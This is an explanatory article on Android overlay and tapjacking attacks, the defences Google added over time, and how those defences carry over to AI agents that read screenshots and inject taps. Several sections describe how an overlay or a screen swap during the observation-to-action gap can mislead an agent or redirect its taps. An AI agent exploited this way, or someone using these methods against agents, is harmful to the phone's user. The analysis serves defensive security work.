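# What Android overlay and tapjacking attacks teach about defending screen-reading AI agents

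## How Android draws screens and delivers taps, and how an AI agent uses them

Android keeps each app away from the others' data, but all apps share the display and touchscreen. A malicious app can exploit this by drawing a window, called an overlay, on top of another app, or by putting a different screen in front of the one the user expects. Often the aim is tapjacking, which means getting the user to tap a control they did not mean to press.

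Researchers have published overlay and tapjacking attacks for more than a decade, and Google has changed Android repeatedly in response. Most of that work assumed a human user who sees the screen and notices fairly quickly when it changes. Phones are now also used by screen-reading agents, AI systems that look at a screenshot or a description of the screen, choose an action and send the tap or text themselves, usually several seconds after looking. Some of Google's defences protect an agent's taps as they protect a person's, but others depend on the user being human. Telling them apart requires knowing how Android draws the screen and delivers touches to apps.

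### Windows and taps

An Android app draws inside a window, and several windows usually share the screen, such as those of the app in use, the status bar, the keyboard, and perhaps a floating chat bubble from another app. A system component called WindowManager controls where the windows sit, which ones lie in front, and the transitions between them. Another, SurfaceFlinger, combines what the apps have drawn into the image on the display. According to the Android Open Source Project's *SurfaceFlinger and WindowManager*, an app that comes to the front receives a surface to draw on, while WindowManager keeps control of how that surface appears.

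SurfaceFlinger goes through its list of layers between refreshes of the display, using new content where an app has supplied it and reusing the old content where none has arrived. It combines the layers into one flat image. A screenshot of that image records colours and shapes but not which app drew them, so a button that a game has drawn over a banking app looks like part of the banking app.

A touch travels the other way. The Android Open Source Project's *Input* traces the path: the touchscreen produces a signal, a driver in the kernel decodes it, a component named InputReader turns it into an Android event, and another named InputDispatcher forwards the event to the appropriate window. The source code that the Android Open Source Project publishes shows how the dispatcher picks that window. It goes through the windows from front to back and takes the first one that accepts a touch at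 that point. (It skips "spy" windows, a special type that can listen in on touches meant for others.)

A window can be visible but not receive touches, in which case Android checks the windows underneath it. A person may therefore see one app at a given spot while their touch goes to another, and much of tapjacking depends on this.

The dispatcher also searches for the target of a touch when the touch arrives, regardless of what was at that spot a second earlier. A tap is little more than a pair of coordinates and a time, with no record of which button the sender meant to press. When a person taps, that record is hardly needed, because they have normally just checked that the button is there.

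### Activities and tasks

Android uses activities and tasks to manage how one screen replaces another. An activity is one screen of an app, and a task is a stack of activities that Android keeps together. Google's *Tasks and the back stack* describes an email app in which one activity shows the list of messages, and choosing a message opens a second activity on top of it. Pressing Back removes the second activity and shows the list again.

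When someone goes to the Home screen and opens another app, the whole email task moves to the background with its stack intact, and a second task comes to the foreground. The foreground app is the one whose activity is on top and receives input. If the user returns to the email app, its top activity resumes where it stopped, with the same scroll position and any text typed into a form. Android clears the stack back to its first activity only after a long absence. Keeping this state lets people return to a half-written message, but it also means that a sensitive screen can sit half completed in the background and come back exactly as it was.

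A task can contain activities from more than one app. Every activity has an affinity, a label for the task it prefers to join, and activities from different apps can share one. An app can also open another app's activity by sending the system a message called an intent, as when a link in a chat opens the browser. This is ordinary, legitimate behaviour, though Google has added limits over time. The foreground can therefore change because the user does something, an app requests it, or an outside event such as a phone call occurs.

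### Two permissions

Opening an activity replaces the screen. To draw over another app's activity while it stays there, an app needs the overlay permission, SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, which lets it create windows that appear above all other apps. Google's developer reference says "Very few apps should use this permission" because such windows are for system-level interaction with the user. For apps built for Android 6.0 or later, the user has to grant it explicitly. Google's *Permissions on Android* lists drawing over other apps among the "particularly powerful actions" that call for a special permission. According to Google's *Request special permissions*, the app has to send the user to a page in the system settings to turn the permission on, rather than showing a pop-up with a button to allow it.

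The overlay permission lets an app draw over other apps, but not read what they show or press their buttons. An accessibility service can do both. Google's *Create your own accessibility service (Views)* defines one as an app that enhances the interface for users with disabilities, or for people temporarily unable to fully interact with a device, such as someone driving or looking after a small child. Google's *Create an accessibility service* lists the familiar examples of screen readers like TalkBack, switch controls and voice control.

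Android gives accessibility services broad access because a screen reader has to know what is on the screen and a voice control has to press things. According to Google's *AccessibilityService*, such a service runs in the background, receives a notice whenever something changes in the interface, such as a click or a shift of focus, and can request the ability to examine the content of the active window. The user turns the service on in the settings, and a dialog then appears. In the example from Google's *Developing an Accessibility Service for Android*, the dialog asks for permission to observe the user's actions, retrieve window content and perform gestures.

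Those abilities are almost everything a screen-reading agent needs, and some agents use the accessibility interface to get them. Google's Play store rules forbid any use of the interface that enables an app to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", though they still permit automation that follows a fixed script written by a person. Google (2025) presented this as a clarification of existing rules, effective January 28, 2026. Its reasons were that such an app can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge or consent. The rule describes a screen-reading agent almost exactly, but it applies only to apps on Google Play and does not cover an open-source agent that somebody installs by hand.

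### What an agent does with all this

*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical Android agent as a loop in which it observes the screen, reasons about what to do next, and acts. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into finer steps for agents that run on a computer with a phone attached. Suppose the user asks for the timetable of a train from Tokyo to Osaka. The agent requests a screenshot from the phone and draws numbered boxes around the buttons and fields it can identify. It then sends the marked-up picture, the user's request and a history of the steps so far to a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The model answers with a short structured decision, for instance to tap element 3. The agent translates that into coordinates, sends them to the phone, and requests a new screenshot. The loop repeats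 until the model reports that the task is finished, an error stops it, or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Some agents work from screenshots alone, some read the element tree, and some use both. The element tree is a structured description of the screen that lists each button or text field with its position, its text and often an identifier. Of the five open-source agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, four relied on screenshots and one, MobA, also used the tree.

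Agents favor pixels because apps come from many different toolkits, and Qian and colleagues point out that complex apps often strip out identifiers or use them inconsistently, while a picture of the screen is always available. An agent that works from the picture can handle unfamiliar apps, but it identifies its target only by its position on the screen.

An agent that reads the tree has a name for the element it wants to press, but whether this makes it safer here depends on how it uses the name. In the loop above, the model chooses element 3, but the agent sends the phone only a pair of coordinates, so the tap lands on whatever is there, just as it would if the agent had worked out the coordinates from pixels. Some agents do refer to a component by its identifier when they act. These should be safer, because an identifier from a messaging app is unlikely to match anything on an unrelated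 screen, but only if the final press goes to the component itself and not to the place where it used to be.

Agents also differ in how they get their taps into the phone. Input that software sends in place of a finger is injected input, and it has three usual routes:

- The Android Debug Bridge, or ADB, is a developer's tool for controlling a phone from a computer. The user has to switch on debugging first, and the agent then runs on the computer. Zhang and colleagues object that this turns a facility for developers into a standing opening for attackers.
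- An accessibility service lets the agent act from an app on the phone itself, with the permissions described above.
- Privileged system access is open to agents that the phone's maker builds in. They can call internal functions that Android withholds from ordinary apps. Samsung's Bixby and Xiaomi's XiaoAi are examples of such built-in assistants.

The route a tap takes matters for some defences because it determines what the system can detect about the tap's origin. For example, the dispatcher's code has a flag that marks events from the accessibility system. The route has much less effect on which window receives the tap. The dispatcher sends injected events that arrive as coordinates, like physical touches, to whichever window is in front at that spot.

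### The gap between looking and tapping

The loop has a weak point between its first stage, when the agent captures the screen, and its last, when it injects its action. Qian and colleagues label these times T<sub>o</sub> and T<sub>a</sub>, and the difference, T<sub>a</sub> − T<sub>o</sub>, is the observation-to-action gap. Most of the gap is the model's computing time, plus the round trip to a server if the model runs in the cloud. In the agents they measured, it lasted seconds. The agent plans as if the screen will stay the same during the gap, but Android doesn't guarantee that it will.

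Security engineers have long called this type of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if the check still held. In the textbook case, a program confirms that a file is safe to open, but another program swaps the file before the first one opens it. An agent checks the screen by taking a screenshot and uses it by tapping, and the screen can change between the two.

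This can go wrong without an attacker. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a message. The agent takes a screenshot of the messaging app, which shows a Send button. While the model is working out the next step, a call comes in and the incoming-call screen replaces the app. The model has only the earlier screenshot, from which it correctly concludes that the next step is to press Send, so the agent injects a tap at the button's coordinates. The dispatcher delivers the tap to the front window at that spot, which is now the call screen. The answer button happens to be there, so the agent answers the call.

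Every part worked correctly here. The model interpreted its screenshot accurately, the agent sent the tap it had planned, and Android delivered the tap by its normal rule. People sometimes make the same mistake when a call comes in just as they tap. But a person keeps watching the screen while deciding, so they are at risk only in the last instant, when it is too late to pull the thumb back. The agent sees nothing between screenshots, so it is at risk for the whole time it spends deciding.

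This is also why older work on overlays covers only part of the problem. An overlay attack on a person generally works by showing something misleading so that the person chooses to press. Agents can be misled in the same way, but an agent's tap can also reach the wrong target after a sound decision. A defence that guarantees an accurate view of the screen at T<sub>o</sub> may therefore do nothing about what happens by T<sub>a</sub>.

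### Three questions to put to a defence

Whether a given defence carries over depends on the answers to three questions.

1. What does it check? It might be the windows a tap passes through, the app that is asking to open a screen, or the time since something last changed. A check on overlays is no help when the whole screen has changed underneath the agent.
2. Who must act on the result? If the system blocks the tap itself, everyone gets the benefit. If Android only passes a warning to the app, the protection is as good as each developer's willingness to use it, and if the warning goes to the person, somebody has to be looking.
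3. What does it assume about the one who taps? It may take for granted a certain reaction time, or eyes that stay on the screen until the finger lands.

The dispatcher contains a small safeguard that illustrates the questions, although nothing in the code suggests that it is meant to stop attackers. Before delivering a touch, the dispatcher compares the event's time stamp with the current time and drops the touch if it is too old, unless a gesture is already in progress. The system does this without help from the app or the user, which is ideal. But the check protects against an outdated decision only if the event is created at about the time the tapper looks at the screen, as it is when a person taps with a finger. An agent creates its event after the model has finished reasoning, so the tap has a fresh time stamp and the dispatcher delivers it, however old the screenshot behind it.

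## Discarding taps that pass through another app's window

Tapjacking began on the web as clickjacking. An attacker's page loads a second site in a transparent frame and shows something tempting at the same spot. The visitor clicks on what they can see, but the click goes to the invisible site, where they may be logged in. A site can protect itself with "frame busting", code that stops its pages from loading inside someone else's.

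Rydstedt, Gourdin and colleagues brought clickjacking to phone browsers in *Framing Attacks on Smart Phones and Dumb Routers* (2010) and named it tap-jacking. It worked better on phones than on desktop computers because an attacker could enlarge the hidden page until one button filled the width of the screen, and could scroll the address bar out of sight. In one demonstration, the page imitated an incoming text message, and tapping the message published a tweet. Of the 500 most popular sites, 53% had a separate mobile version and 14% defended their main site with frame busting, but the researchers found only two that used it on both. Some developers told them that clickjacking was not an issue on phones.

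Apps had the same weakness outside the browser. An Android toast is a short message that an app shows over whatever else is on the screen, and a touch on a toast went through to the app below. In *UI Redressing Attacks on Android Devices* (2012), Niemietz and Schwenk credit David Richardson with pointing this out in 2010 and Jack Mannino with a working demonstration in 2011, in which the toast filled the whole display. They extended the attack to more apps and to the home screen.

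Niemietz and Schwenk's main example is a free calculator that has no permission to make calls. The phone app is open underneath it with a premium-rate number already entered, and the calculator shows a harmless-looking button exactly over the call button. One tap starts the call, and the victim's only clue is a green phone icon in the notification bar. They could also alter contacts and install apps this way. The malicious app needed no permission for any of this because Android treated the taps as the user's own.

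### The obscured-touch flag

Android already had a partial defense, a marker on each touch called the obscured-touch flag. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) explains that Android sets the flag if the touch passed through a different overlay before reaching its destination. The button that receives the touch can then discard it or ask the user to confirm. Developers who don't want to write that check can turn on a setting called the touch filter for any part of their app, and Android will drop the flagged touches.

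The flag records that a tap passed through another window, but not what that window looked like. *ClickShield* (Possemato, Lanzi and colleagues, 2018) notes that Android sets the flag whether the overlay is opaque or transparent, so the app can't tell from the flag whether a picture hid the button completely or a faint tint covered the whole screen.

The flag also covers only the point that the finger touched. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Add new MotionEvent flag for partially obscured windows*, Android's engineers later restricted it to cases where another window covered that exact spot, as screen layouts grew more complex and many windows overlapped for ordinary reasons. If a dialog asks whether an app may read all the user's messages, an attacker can cover the question with a friendlier one and leave the real OK button clear. No other window covers the point the user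 touches, so Android doesn't set the flag. Fratantonio and colleagues got around the flag this way, by covering everything except the button.

To fix this, the engineers added a second flag, which Android sets when another window overlaps any part of the target window. At first they used it only for Android's own dialogs, whose layout and position they knew and which other windows were unlikely to overlap. Android 10 made the flag available to all developers, according to Android Developers' *Class android.view.MotionEvent*.

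The touch filter does not use this second flag. Rufino's *Adjust docs around obscured flags and filter touches API*, a change to Android's source code, clarified that the filter removes only touches where something covers the touched location, and that a touch never carries both flags. A developer who only switches on the filter has no protection when something covers the question but not the button. They have to write a separate check, which Google's Android Developers guide *Tapjacking* warns can interfere with harmless apps, in some cases so badly that developers cannot use it. For example, a floating chat bubble in the corner of the screen overlaps whatever app is open, so a banking app that enforced the second flag would ignore every tap until the bubble was gone.

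### Why so few apps used it

Niemietz and Schwenk mainly criticized the touch filter for being off by default, which meant it protected only apps whose developers knew about tapjacking. Android's own phone app did not use it, which is why their calculator could place calls. Older phones also lacked the filter, and in March 2012 fewer than 70% of devices ran a version of Android recent enough to have it.

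Six years later, the situation was not much better. Possemato and colleagues tried tapjacking on a fully updated Android 8.0 phone, against Google's Play Store, Chrome, Gmail and Authenticator, as well as WhatsApp, Signal, Facebook, Twitter and the security app Lookout. They found none that used even the first flag. One stolen tap could send an email the attacker had written, two could install an app from the Play Store and open it, and three could silently turn off Lookout's security checks. They had reported the Play Store attack to Google in August 2017, and it still worked when they published.

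They chose these apps by hand to show how far the problem reached, so the result is not an adoption rate, and nobody seems to have published a count across a large sample of apps. But the list includes Google's store and a security app, so ordinary developers are unlikely to have done much better. The exceptions were in Android itself, where Fratantonio and colleagues found that the flag protected the dialog that turns on an accessibility service and the switches that grant permissions.

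Ignorance may explain some of this, but Possemato and colleagues blame compatibility. Many people use screen filters, apps such as Twilight that tint the display red in the evening. A screen filter keeps a see-through overlay on top of everything, and Android flags every touch that passes through it. An app that discards flagged touches therefore stops responding while a filter is running. By the researchers' most conservative estimate, these filters had tens of millions of users. A developer who turned on the protection could expect complaints about a broken app and would rarely learn of an attack it had prevented.

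### Telling harmful overlays from harmless ones

Niemietz and Schwenk had proposed taking the decision away from developers by adding a protective layer between apps that would stop every touch from passing from one to another. They could not build it because Android let them put a window in front of another app but not behind it. Possemato and colleagues objected that such a layer would break the screen filters too. Their own system, ClickShield, tries to detect whether an overlay could deceive the user.

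ClickShield's design is based on two surveys of how apps use the screen. In the first, which covered 67 sensitive screens from settings pages to banking apps, the information a user needs in order to decide was always in the middle. The second covered 60 apps that draw overlays, and nearly all the harmless overlays that stayed up for long were either small widgets at the edge of the screen or uniform tints across the whole of it. ClickShield therefore ignores overlays at the edges and checks whether anything covering the middle is a uniform tint.

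This check runs only when a tap arrives at a button that the developer has marked as sensitive. The system then takes two images, one of what the app drew and one of what is on the display with all the overlays included. Android mixes colours by a simple formula. If D is the colour of a point in the app's own image, S the colour of the overlay there, and α the overlay's opacity from 0 to 1, then the colour on the display is

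O = αS + (1 − α)D

ClickShield knows O and D and wants S and α. A single point isn't enough, because it gives three equations (for red, green and blue) with four unknowns. So the system provisionally assumes that the overlay is the same everywhere, which means that any two points share the same S and α. Subtracting the equation for one point from the equation for the other removes S:

α = 1 − (O₁ − O₂) / (D₁ − D₂)

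An even tint reduces the contrast between any two points by the same proportion. If two points differ by 100 units of red in the app's image but by only 70 on the display, the overlay's opacity, α, is 30%. ClickShield then uses α to calculate the overlay's colour across the middle of the screen and checks whether the tint is even. If the colour varies too much, or if the overlay is almost opaque, ClickShield withholds the tap, hides the overlays, shows a warning and asks the user to tap again.

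Possemato and colleagues tested ClickShield on 104 pairs of images. It caught all 57 malicious cases, including an overlay that changed only a few pixels to turn a price of 2.99 into 1.99, and an attack that another security team published after ClickShield was finished. It raised one false alarm in the 47 harmless cases, for an app that shows a video preview in the middle of the screen. The analysis took about 13 milliseconds on a 2015 phone.

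These are good results for comparing the two images, but they come from a benchmark that the same researchers built, and 47 of the 57 malicious cases were their own simulations. Still images also can't test timing. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could remove the overlay just before the tap, and they suggest treating any sudden change at that moment as suspicious, as earlier work had proposed. ClickShield still needs each developer to mark the sensitive buttons, though more of them might do so if they no longer feared breaking screen filters.

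### Android 12 blocks the touch itself

Since Android 12, released in 2021, the operating system has dropped suspicious touches before they reach the app. Previously, the flag only marked these touches, and developers had to decide how to handle them. Android Developers' *Compatibility framework changes (Android 12)* lists the block as switched on for all apps, including old ones that haven't been updated.

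The change that introduced the block, *Block untrusted touches in InputDispatcher*, sets out the rules, and OmniROM, a variant of Android, keeps a public copy. Once the dispatcher has found the window that should get a touch, it checks for visible windows from other apps above that point. Most kinds of window from an untrusted app cause it to block the touch, but overlays drawn with the overlay permission do so only if they hide too much of what is underneath.

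To measure that, the dispatcher combines the opacities of each app's overlays at that point. This counters a trick that Possemato and colleagues had demonstrated, stacking several see-through overlays so that they look solid. Two overlays from one app that are each 60% opaque let through 40% of 40%, or 16%, of the picture below, so together they are 84% opaque. The dispatcher compares the highest combined opacity for any one app with a limit, which Android Developers' *Behavior changes* gives as 0.8 by default. The two overlays in the example exceed it, so the dispatcher discards the touch.

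The same document lists the other exceptions. Touches may pass through windows that belong to the same app, windows that Android trusts, and windows that are invisible or completely transparent. Developers can also turn the block off for testing, for one app or for the whole phone, from a connected computer. Phones set up to run an agent through the Android Debug Bridge use the same kind of connection, so it is worth checking whether the block is still on.

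Google's tapjacking guide justifies the leniency towards overlays by saying that the user has to grant the permission. This argument is rather weak, because someone who allows a music player to show a floating button has hardly agreed to let their taps pass through it onto a payment screen. The opacity limit is easier to defend, because it lets screen filters keep working, which the touch filter did not. At an opacity of 0.8, a fifth of the underlying picture still shows through, but a person might not notice a payment screen that faint behind something brighter.

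Even this compromise broke a number of overlay apps, Rufino reports in *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE*, a later change to Android's code. Google had expected some breakage and had contacted developers, but the problem was more widespread than it thought, and a phone maker complained. In response, Android capped the opacity of overlays that let touches through. An app that asks for a solid overlay now gets a slightly see-through one, and touches can pass through it.

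The block also ended the toast attacks. Android 11 had stopped newer apps from showing custom toasts from the background, but attackers could still show some by queuing them beforehand. The tapjacking guide describes both problems as fully fixed in Android 12.

The block doesn't stop an attack that covers the question but leaves the OK button uncovered, because the tap doesn't pass through another app's window. According to both Google's guide and a newer version from Android Developers, Android has no default protection against this attack. The apps that broke show that the block takes effect on real phones, and its rules leave little room for the original attack with a solid overlay, but there seems to be no independent test of how many attacks it stops in practice.

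### Hiding overlays altogether

A more drastic option is to remove all overlays while a sensitive screen is open. Android has done this for its accessibility and permission settings since version 7.1.2. Possemato and colleagues considered this very effective, because nothing remains on the screen to confuse the user, and it works equally well whether the overlay covers the button or the text around it. But they argued against offering it to ordinary apps, because it would let one app interfere with what others display, and people with a screen filter would see the tint flicker off and on.

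Since Android 12, an app can request a permission that, according to Google, lets it opt out of having other apps' overlays drawn over it. But a note in a copy of Android's code published by e Foundation, which develops an Android variant, describes a type of system overlay that stays visible even when an app has asked to hide overlays, and that third-party apps may not create.

This looks like the best protection available for a banking app, and losing a screen tint while paying a bill is only a minor irritation. But each developer again has to know about the protection and switch it on. Judging by the history of the touch filter, many probably won't, although the compatibility problem is smaller here because the app keeps responding to taps.

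### Does the check apply to an agent's taps?

The Android 12 block looks the most likely of these defences to carry over to a screen-reading agent, because the system enforces it without help from the app or the user. In OmniROM's copy of a more recent version of the dispatcher, the check runs just before the touch is delivered. The dispatcher looks for other apps' windows above the target window at the point of the touch, and drops the touch if they obscure the target too much. The check doesn't depend on who is tapping, what they saw or how long they took to decide. An agent that taps a fake button on a solid overlay should therefore be as safe as a person who does the same.

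Google does not state in its description of the block whether it covers injected input, but the evidence suggests that it does. The code that performs the check makes no exception for injected taps, though code elsewhere could. The original change also came with automated tests, which have to produce touches in software, so the block presumably applies to at least some taps that no finger made. Anyone who relies on the block for an agent should test it on the phone and with the input route that the agent will use.

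After a blocked tap, the next screenshot looks the same as the last, so the model may treat the tap as a miss and try again until it reaches its limit. The only harm is a failed task, but the agent doesn't detect that something suspicious was going on. Android's system log does record the name of the app whose window was in the way. An agent that can read the log, as one connected through the debug bridge usually can, could then stop and tell the user.

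An accessibility service can send a gesture to a point on the screen, which the dispatcher treats like any other touch. As Fratantonio and colleagues describe, it can also tell a particular button to perform its click action. That request contains no coordinates and passes through no windows, so the dispatcher's check doesn't apply. Google has not documented whether Android looks for overlays in this case by some other means, so the safest assumption is that it doesn't. The click will at least reach the button the agent named, whatever lies on top of it, but this doesn't protect an agent that chose the button because of a false description drawn over the screen.

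The older touch filter now has a second function that affects agents directly. According to *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025), any part of an app with the filter switched on also counts as sensitive data, and an accessibility service can read it or act on it only if the service has declared itself an accessibility tool. Google Play rejects apps that make this declaration falsely, and Google's malware scanner blocks them on users' phones. The announcement lists the change under Android 16, but Microsoft's *View.AccessibilityDataSensitiveAuto Field*, which reproduces Android's developer reference, dates it to Android 14.

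The rule was aimed at malware that reads passwords from the screen and injects touches. Revolut, a financial app, had built its own defence against such malware and welcomed the official one. But the rule also applies to an AI agent that runs as an accessibility service and is not a tool for people with disabilities. Manuel and Clifford recommend the filter, or an equivalent setting, for login pages, payment screens and anything else that shows personal or financial data. As more developers follow that advice, such an agent will be unable to use more of these screens. It is protected from tapjacking there only because it cannot press the button at all. The announcement does not cover agents that work through the debug bridge, which are not accessibility services.

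Hiding overlays should work for agents with fewer complications than blocking touches. Once Android has removed the overlays, they are gone from both the agent's screenshot and the path of its tap, so the agent reasons from an accurate picture. The touch block leaves overlays in the screenshot, so one that is faint enough to let touches through can still influence the model's decision.

These checks also leave the observation-to-action gap unprotected, because they examine the screen only when the tap arrives. If an overlay was present when the agent took its screenshot but is gone when the tap lands, the dispatcher finds no overlay and delivers the tap. Possemato and colleagues had the same concern about human users and suggested watching for sudden changes. That makes sense when the person has been watching the screen continuously and the attacker has only a fraction of a second to act.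 A change early in an agent's gap would no longer look sudden by the time the tap arrived.

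## Cloak and Dagger and the permissions behind overlays

The touch block and the obscured-touch flag deal with overlays already on the screen. Google can also restrict which apps may draw overlays. The best-known argument for restricting them is *Cloak and Dagger*, in which Fratantonio and colleagues studied what a malicious app could do if it had the overlay permission and was also an accessibility service.

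### Why the two permissions are worse together

A malicious app with only one of these permissions has trouble staying hidden. If it can only draw over other apps, it can't respond properly to what the user does. A fake login page, for example, can collect a password but can't log the user in, so the user presses the button and wonders why nothing happened. If the app can only use an accessibility service, it can press buttons and enter text, but the user sees the results on the screen.

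An app with both permissions can act in the real app while showing the user something else. It can complete the login behind the fake page, so the user ends up where they expected to be. "Cloak and Dagger" argues that this undermines an assumption behind much of phone security, that the user will eventually notice something odd and act on it.

Few apps requested both the overlay and accessibility permissions. Of 4,455 top apps on the Play Store, 454 (about 10%) requested the overlay permission, mostly for floating widgets such as music controls and chat bubbles. Only 24 used an accessibility service, and 17 required both. None of the 24 was purely for people with disabilities, and most were security apps such as password managers and antivirus programs. Because so few apps combined the two permissions, the researchers thought Google could check each one by hand. They had easily gotten a demonstration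 app with both permissions accepted on the store.

### A permission granted without asking

According to Help Net Security's *Google’s plan to foil screen-hijacking malware in Android O* (2017), 74% of ransomware, 57% of adware and 14% of banking malware already abused the overlay permission. To make the permission harder to get, Android 6.0 had required users to turn it on themselves, but some didn't, so legitimate apps such as Facebook lost features. Google responded in version 6.0.1 by granting the permission automatically to apps from the Play Store, as SC Magazine's *Android O will reportedly fix dangerous permissions flaw exposing users to attacks* explains.

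Few users would have noticed that an app could draw over others, because Android had also stopped listing permissions at installation for apps built for Android 6.0 or later. CommonsWare's *SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW* (2016) reported the change in March of that year and suggested that people check their settings to see which apps had the permission.

An accessibility service still needed the user's approval, but Fratantonio and colleagues showed that an app with the overlay permission could trick people into giving it. They tested this on 20 people, using a phone where the overlay permission was already on, as it would be for an app installed from the Play Store. Each participant tried the demonstration app, which played a video, and then logged in to Facebook with a test account. Participants did both tasks twice, once with the attack running and once without. During the attack, the app obtained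 accessibility access, installed a second app with every permission turned on, and stole the Facebook password.

None of the 20 participants suspected anything. Two saw glitches during the login because of a bug in the demonstration, but even after the researchers explained the attack and let them try again, they couldn't tell which login was under attack. At the end, the researchers told all the participants that the app was malicious and let them explore the phone, but nobody worked out what had happened. One person found the second app in the settings but took it for part of Android because it was named "Google Parental Control". Only two participants knew what the overlay permission allowed, five knew what an accessibility service was, and nobody knew both.

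All the participants came from Georgia Tech, according to the slides for the researchers' talk that summer, *Cloak & Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017). They were a small and unusual group, and people have little reason to be careful with a borrowed phone and a test account. But unlike real victims, they had a clean run to compare with and were asking themselves whether anything was different, so ordinary users seem unlikely to do much better.

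### The researchers' remedy

Fratantonio and colleagues proposed that developers should be able to mark a button, a text field, a whole activity or an entire app as sensitive. Android would then enforce several limits around it:

- Other apps could still create overlays, but Android would not show them while the user was dealing with a sensitive control.
- Android would ignore input if something had covered the control in the past few seconds.
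- Accessibility services could not press sensitive buttons. They could still fill in text fields, so that password managers would continue to work.
- No app could read what a sensitive control contained, or learn that the user had pressed it.

The developer would only have to set one flag, without writing code to handle suspicious taps. For apps with a good reason to appear on top of a login page, the researchers suggested a standard pop-up that Android itself would draw and label with the requesting app's name.

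The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in the plan. Like the touch filter, it depended on developers to mark the right controls. Hiding sensitive controls from accessibility services could also hurt the people those services are for, so the researchers suggested giving full access only to apps that carry the system's own signature. That would considerably restrict someone who relies on a voice-control app from an independent developer.

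Meanwhile, they asked Google to stop granting the overlay permission automatically, which required only an update to the Play Store app.

Google was slow to act on the findings. According to the slides, the researchers reported the accessibility problems in August 2016. Google first classed them as intended behavior, then as high severity, and in November decided not to fix them because "limiting those services would render the device unusable". The objection had some merit, since a screen reader that can't read the screen is useless. But all the attacks still worked on a fully updated phone in July 2017. Google said publicly that Play Protect, its malware scanner, would now block such apps and that Android 8 would add further protections.

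### Making the overlay permission harder to get

The automatic grant seems to have ended with Android 10. Android Police's *Android Q steps up the fight up against overlay based malware* (2019) reports that in a test version, users had to grant the permission to Play Store apps manually. Apps from elsewhere lost it after 30 seconds, although an overlay that was already running stayed until the app restarted. Two months later, Android Police's *Google will entirely kill the overlay permission in a future Android release* (2019) reported that Google planned to remove the permission altogether. Google had set no date, and the permission was still there in Android 15.

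Android 11 added another obstacle. Until then, an app could send the user directly to its own switch for the permission. Now it can only open the general settings page, where the user has to find the app in a list. Google says the change is meant to make the decision "more intentional".

Two kinds of app can still get the permission just by requesting it: those that screen calls and those that are capturing the screen. Google made the second exception mainly for people who stream games. An app that gets the permission this way loses it when it stops capturing. An agent that captures the screen the same way would presumably qualify too.

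### Restricted settings

Android 13 introduced restricted settings for sideloaded apps, which come from outside an app store, for instance through a browser or a messaging app. Users can't give such an app accessibility access or let it read notifications until they lift the restriction on the app's settings page. Google (2024) announced an expansion of the feature in Android 15, aimed at the permissions that fraudsters most often abuse.

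The Android Open Source Project's *Android 15* (2024) sets out the rules that phone makers must follow. Restricted settings now cover the overlay permission, along with access to text messages and the power to administer the device. Phone makers must turn restricted settings on by default and require the user's confirmation for each app. Google also strongly recommends that they offer no switch for turning the feature off altogether.

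Apps from app stores, including stores that Google doesn't run, are exempt from restricted settings. Android Authority's *Android 15 cracks down on sideloaded apps even harder to protect users* (2024) takes this as a reason to believe that the aim is security and not just protecting Google's store. But the exemption means that restricted settings don't apply to a malicious app that gets into a store, as the Cloak and Dagger demonstration app did.

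Sideloaded apps were also a problem. Kaspersky's *Restricted Settings in Android 13 and 14* describes malware getting around the feature in both versions. Android Authority expected Android 15 to close the loophole (*Android 15 may make it even harder for sideloaded apps*, April 2024), but wrote that September that Google did not seem to have deployed the new mechanism yet.

The user can always lift the restriction. Google advises against this unless they trust the developer, but notes that some legitimate apps need it lifted, such as those for people with disabilities. A scammer on the phone can talk someone through the same steps. Google evidently worries about this, because Android now stops people from granting accessibility access during a call with someone who isn't in their contacts (Google, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025*, 2025).

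### Who may use an accessibility service

Google first tried to restrict accessibility services in 2017 but gave up after developers protested, as XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* recounts. Its second, more cautious attempt has, since November 2021, required developers whose Play Store apps target Android 12 and use the accessibility interface to declare what they use it for. Most must also explain that use to the user and get consent.

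Apps that Google accepts as accessibility tools don't need that extra consent. An app qualifies only if its main purpose is to help people with disabilities, as with screen readers and Braille systems. Password managers, antivirus apps, automation tools and assistants don't qualify. By this definition, probably none of the 24 apps in the 2017 survey would qualify.

At first the distinction mostly meant more paperwork, but Google has since added technical limits based on it. Google announced in *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) that in Android 17, Advanced Protection would take accessibility access away from every app that isn't labelled as an accessibility tool. Advanced Protection is an optional mode that turns on several protections at once for people who want stronger security. Help Net Security's *What’s new in Android 17?* lists the restriction among the features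 of the finished release.

Advanced Protection also blocks harmless apps. For Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*, a reporter tested the mode with dynamicSpot, an app that shows floating notifications. Android refused to give the app accessibility access, and the reporter could use it only by turning off Advanced Protection entirely. On a phone with Android 16, the app worked with the mode on.

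### Hiding sensitive controls from accessibility services

The touch filter now also blocks accessibility services that are not accessibility tools from accessing the control it protects. It does this using an attribute that developers can also set separately on any button or text field. Google's *API Diff Specification* (2023) lists the attribute as new in Android 14.

Esper, a company that manages Android devices, tested an early version with a mock authenticator app. The app displayed a login code in three ways: without protection, with an older setting that keeps content out of screenshots, and with the new attribute. An accessibility service could read the code in the first two cases but not in the third. The test covered only one app, but it shows that the attribute worked and that the screenshot setting was no substitute for it.

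This feature and the option to hide overlays, which Google's *API Diff Specification* (2021) lists among the additions in Android 12, give developers much of what Fratantonio and colleagues proposed, but developers have to know about two separate features. Android also decides based on the type of app requesting access, whereas the original proposal would have stopped nearly all accessibility services from pressing a sensitive button. Google's version is better for people with disabilities, but it depends on malware being unable to pass itself off as an accessibility tool, which Play Store reviews and Google's malware scanner are supposed to ensure.

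### Has any of this worked?

There is little direct evidence on whether these changes reduced abuse. Google has not published figures on overlay or accessibility abuse before and after each change, and malware authors may have changed their methods. The abuse hasn't stopped, though. In its report on the new attribute, Heise's *Android* lists the banking trojan Anatsa and Copybara as examples of malware that uses accessibility features.

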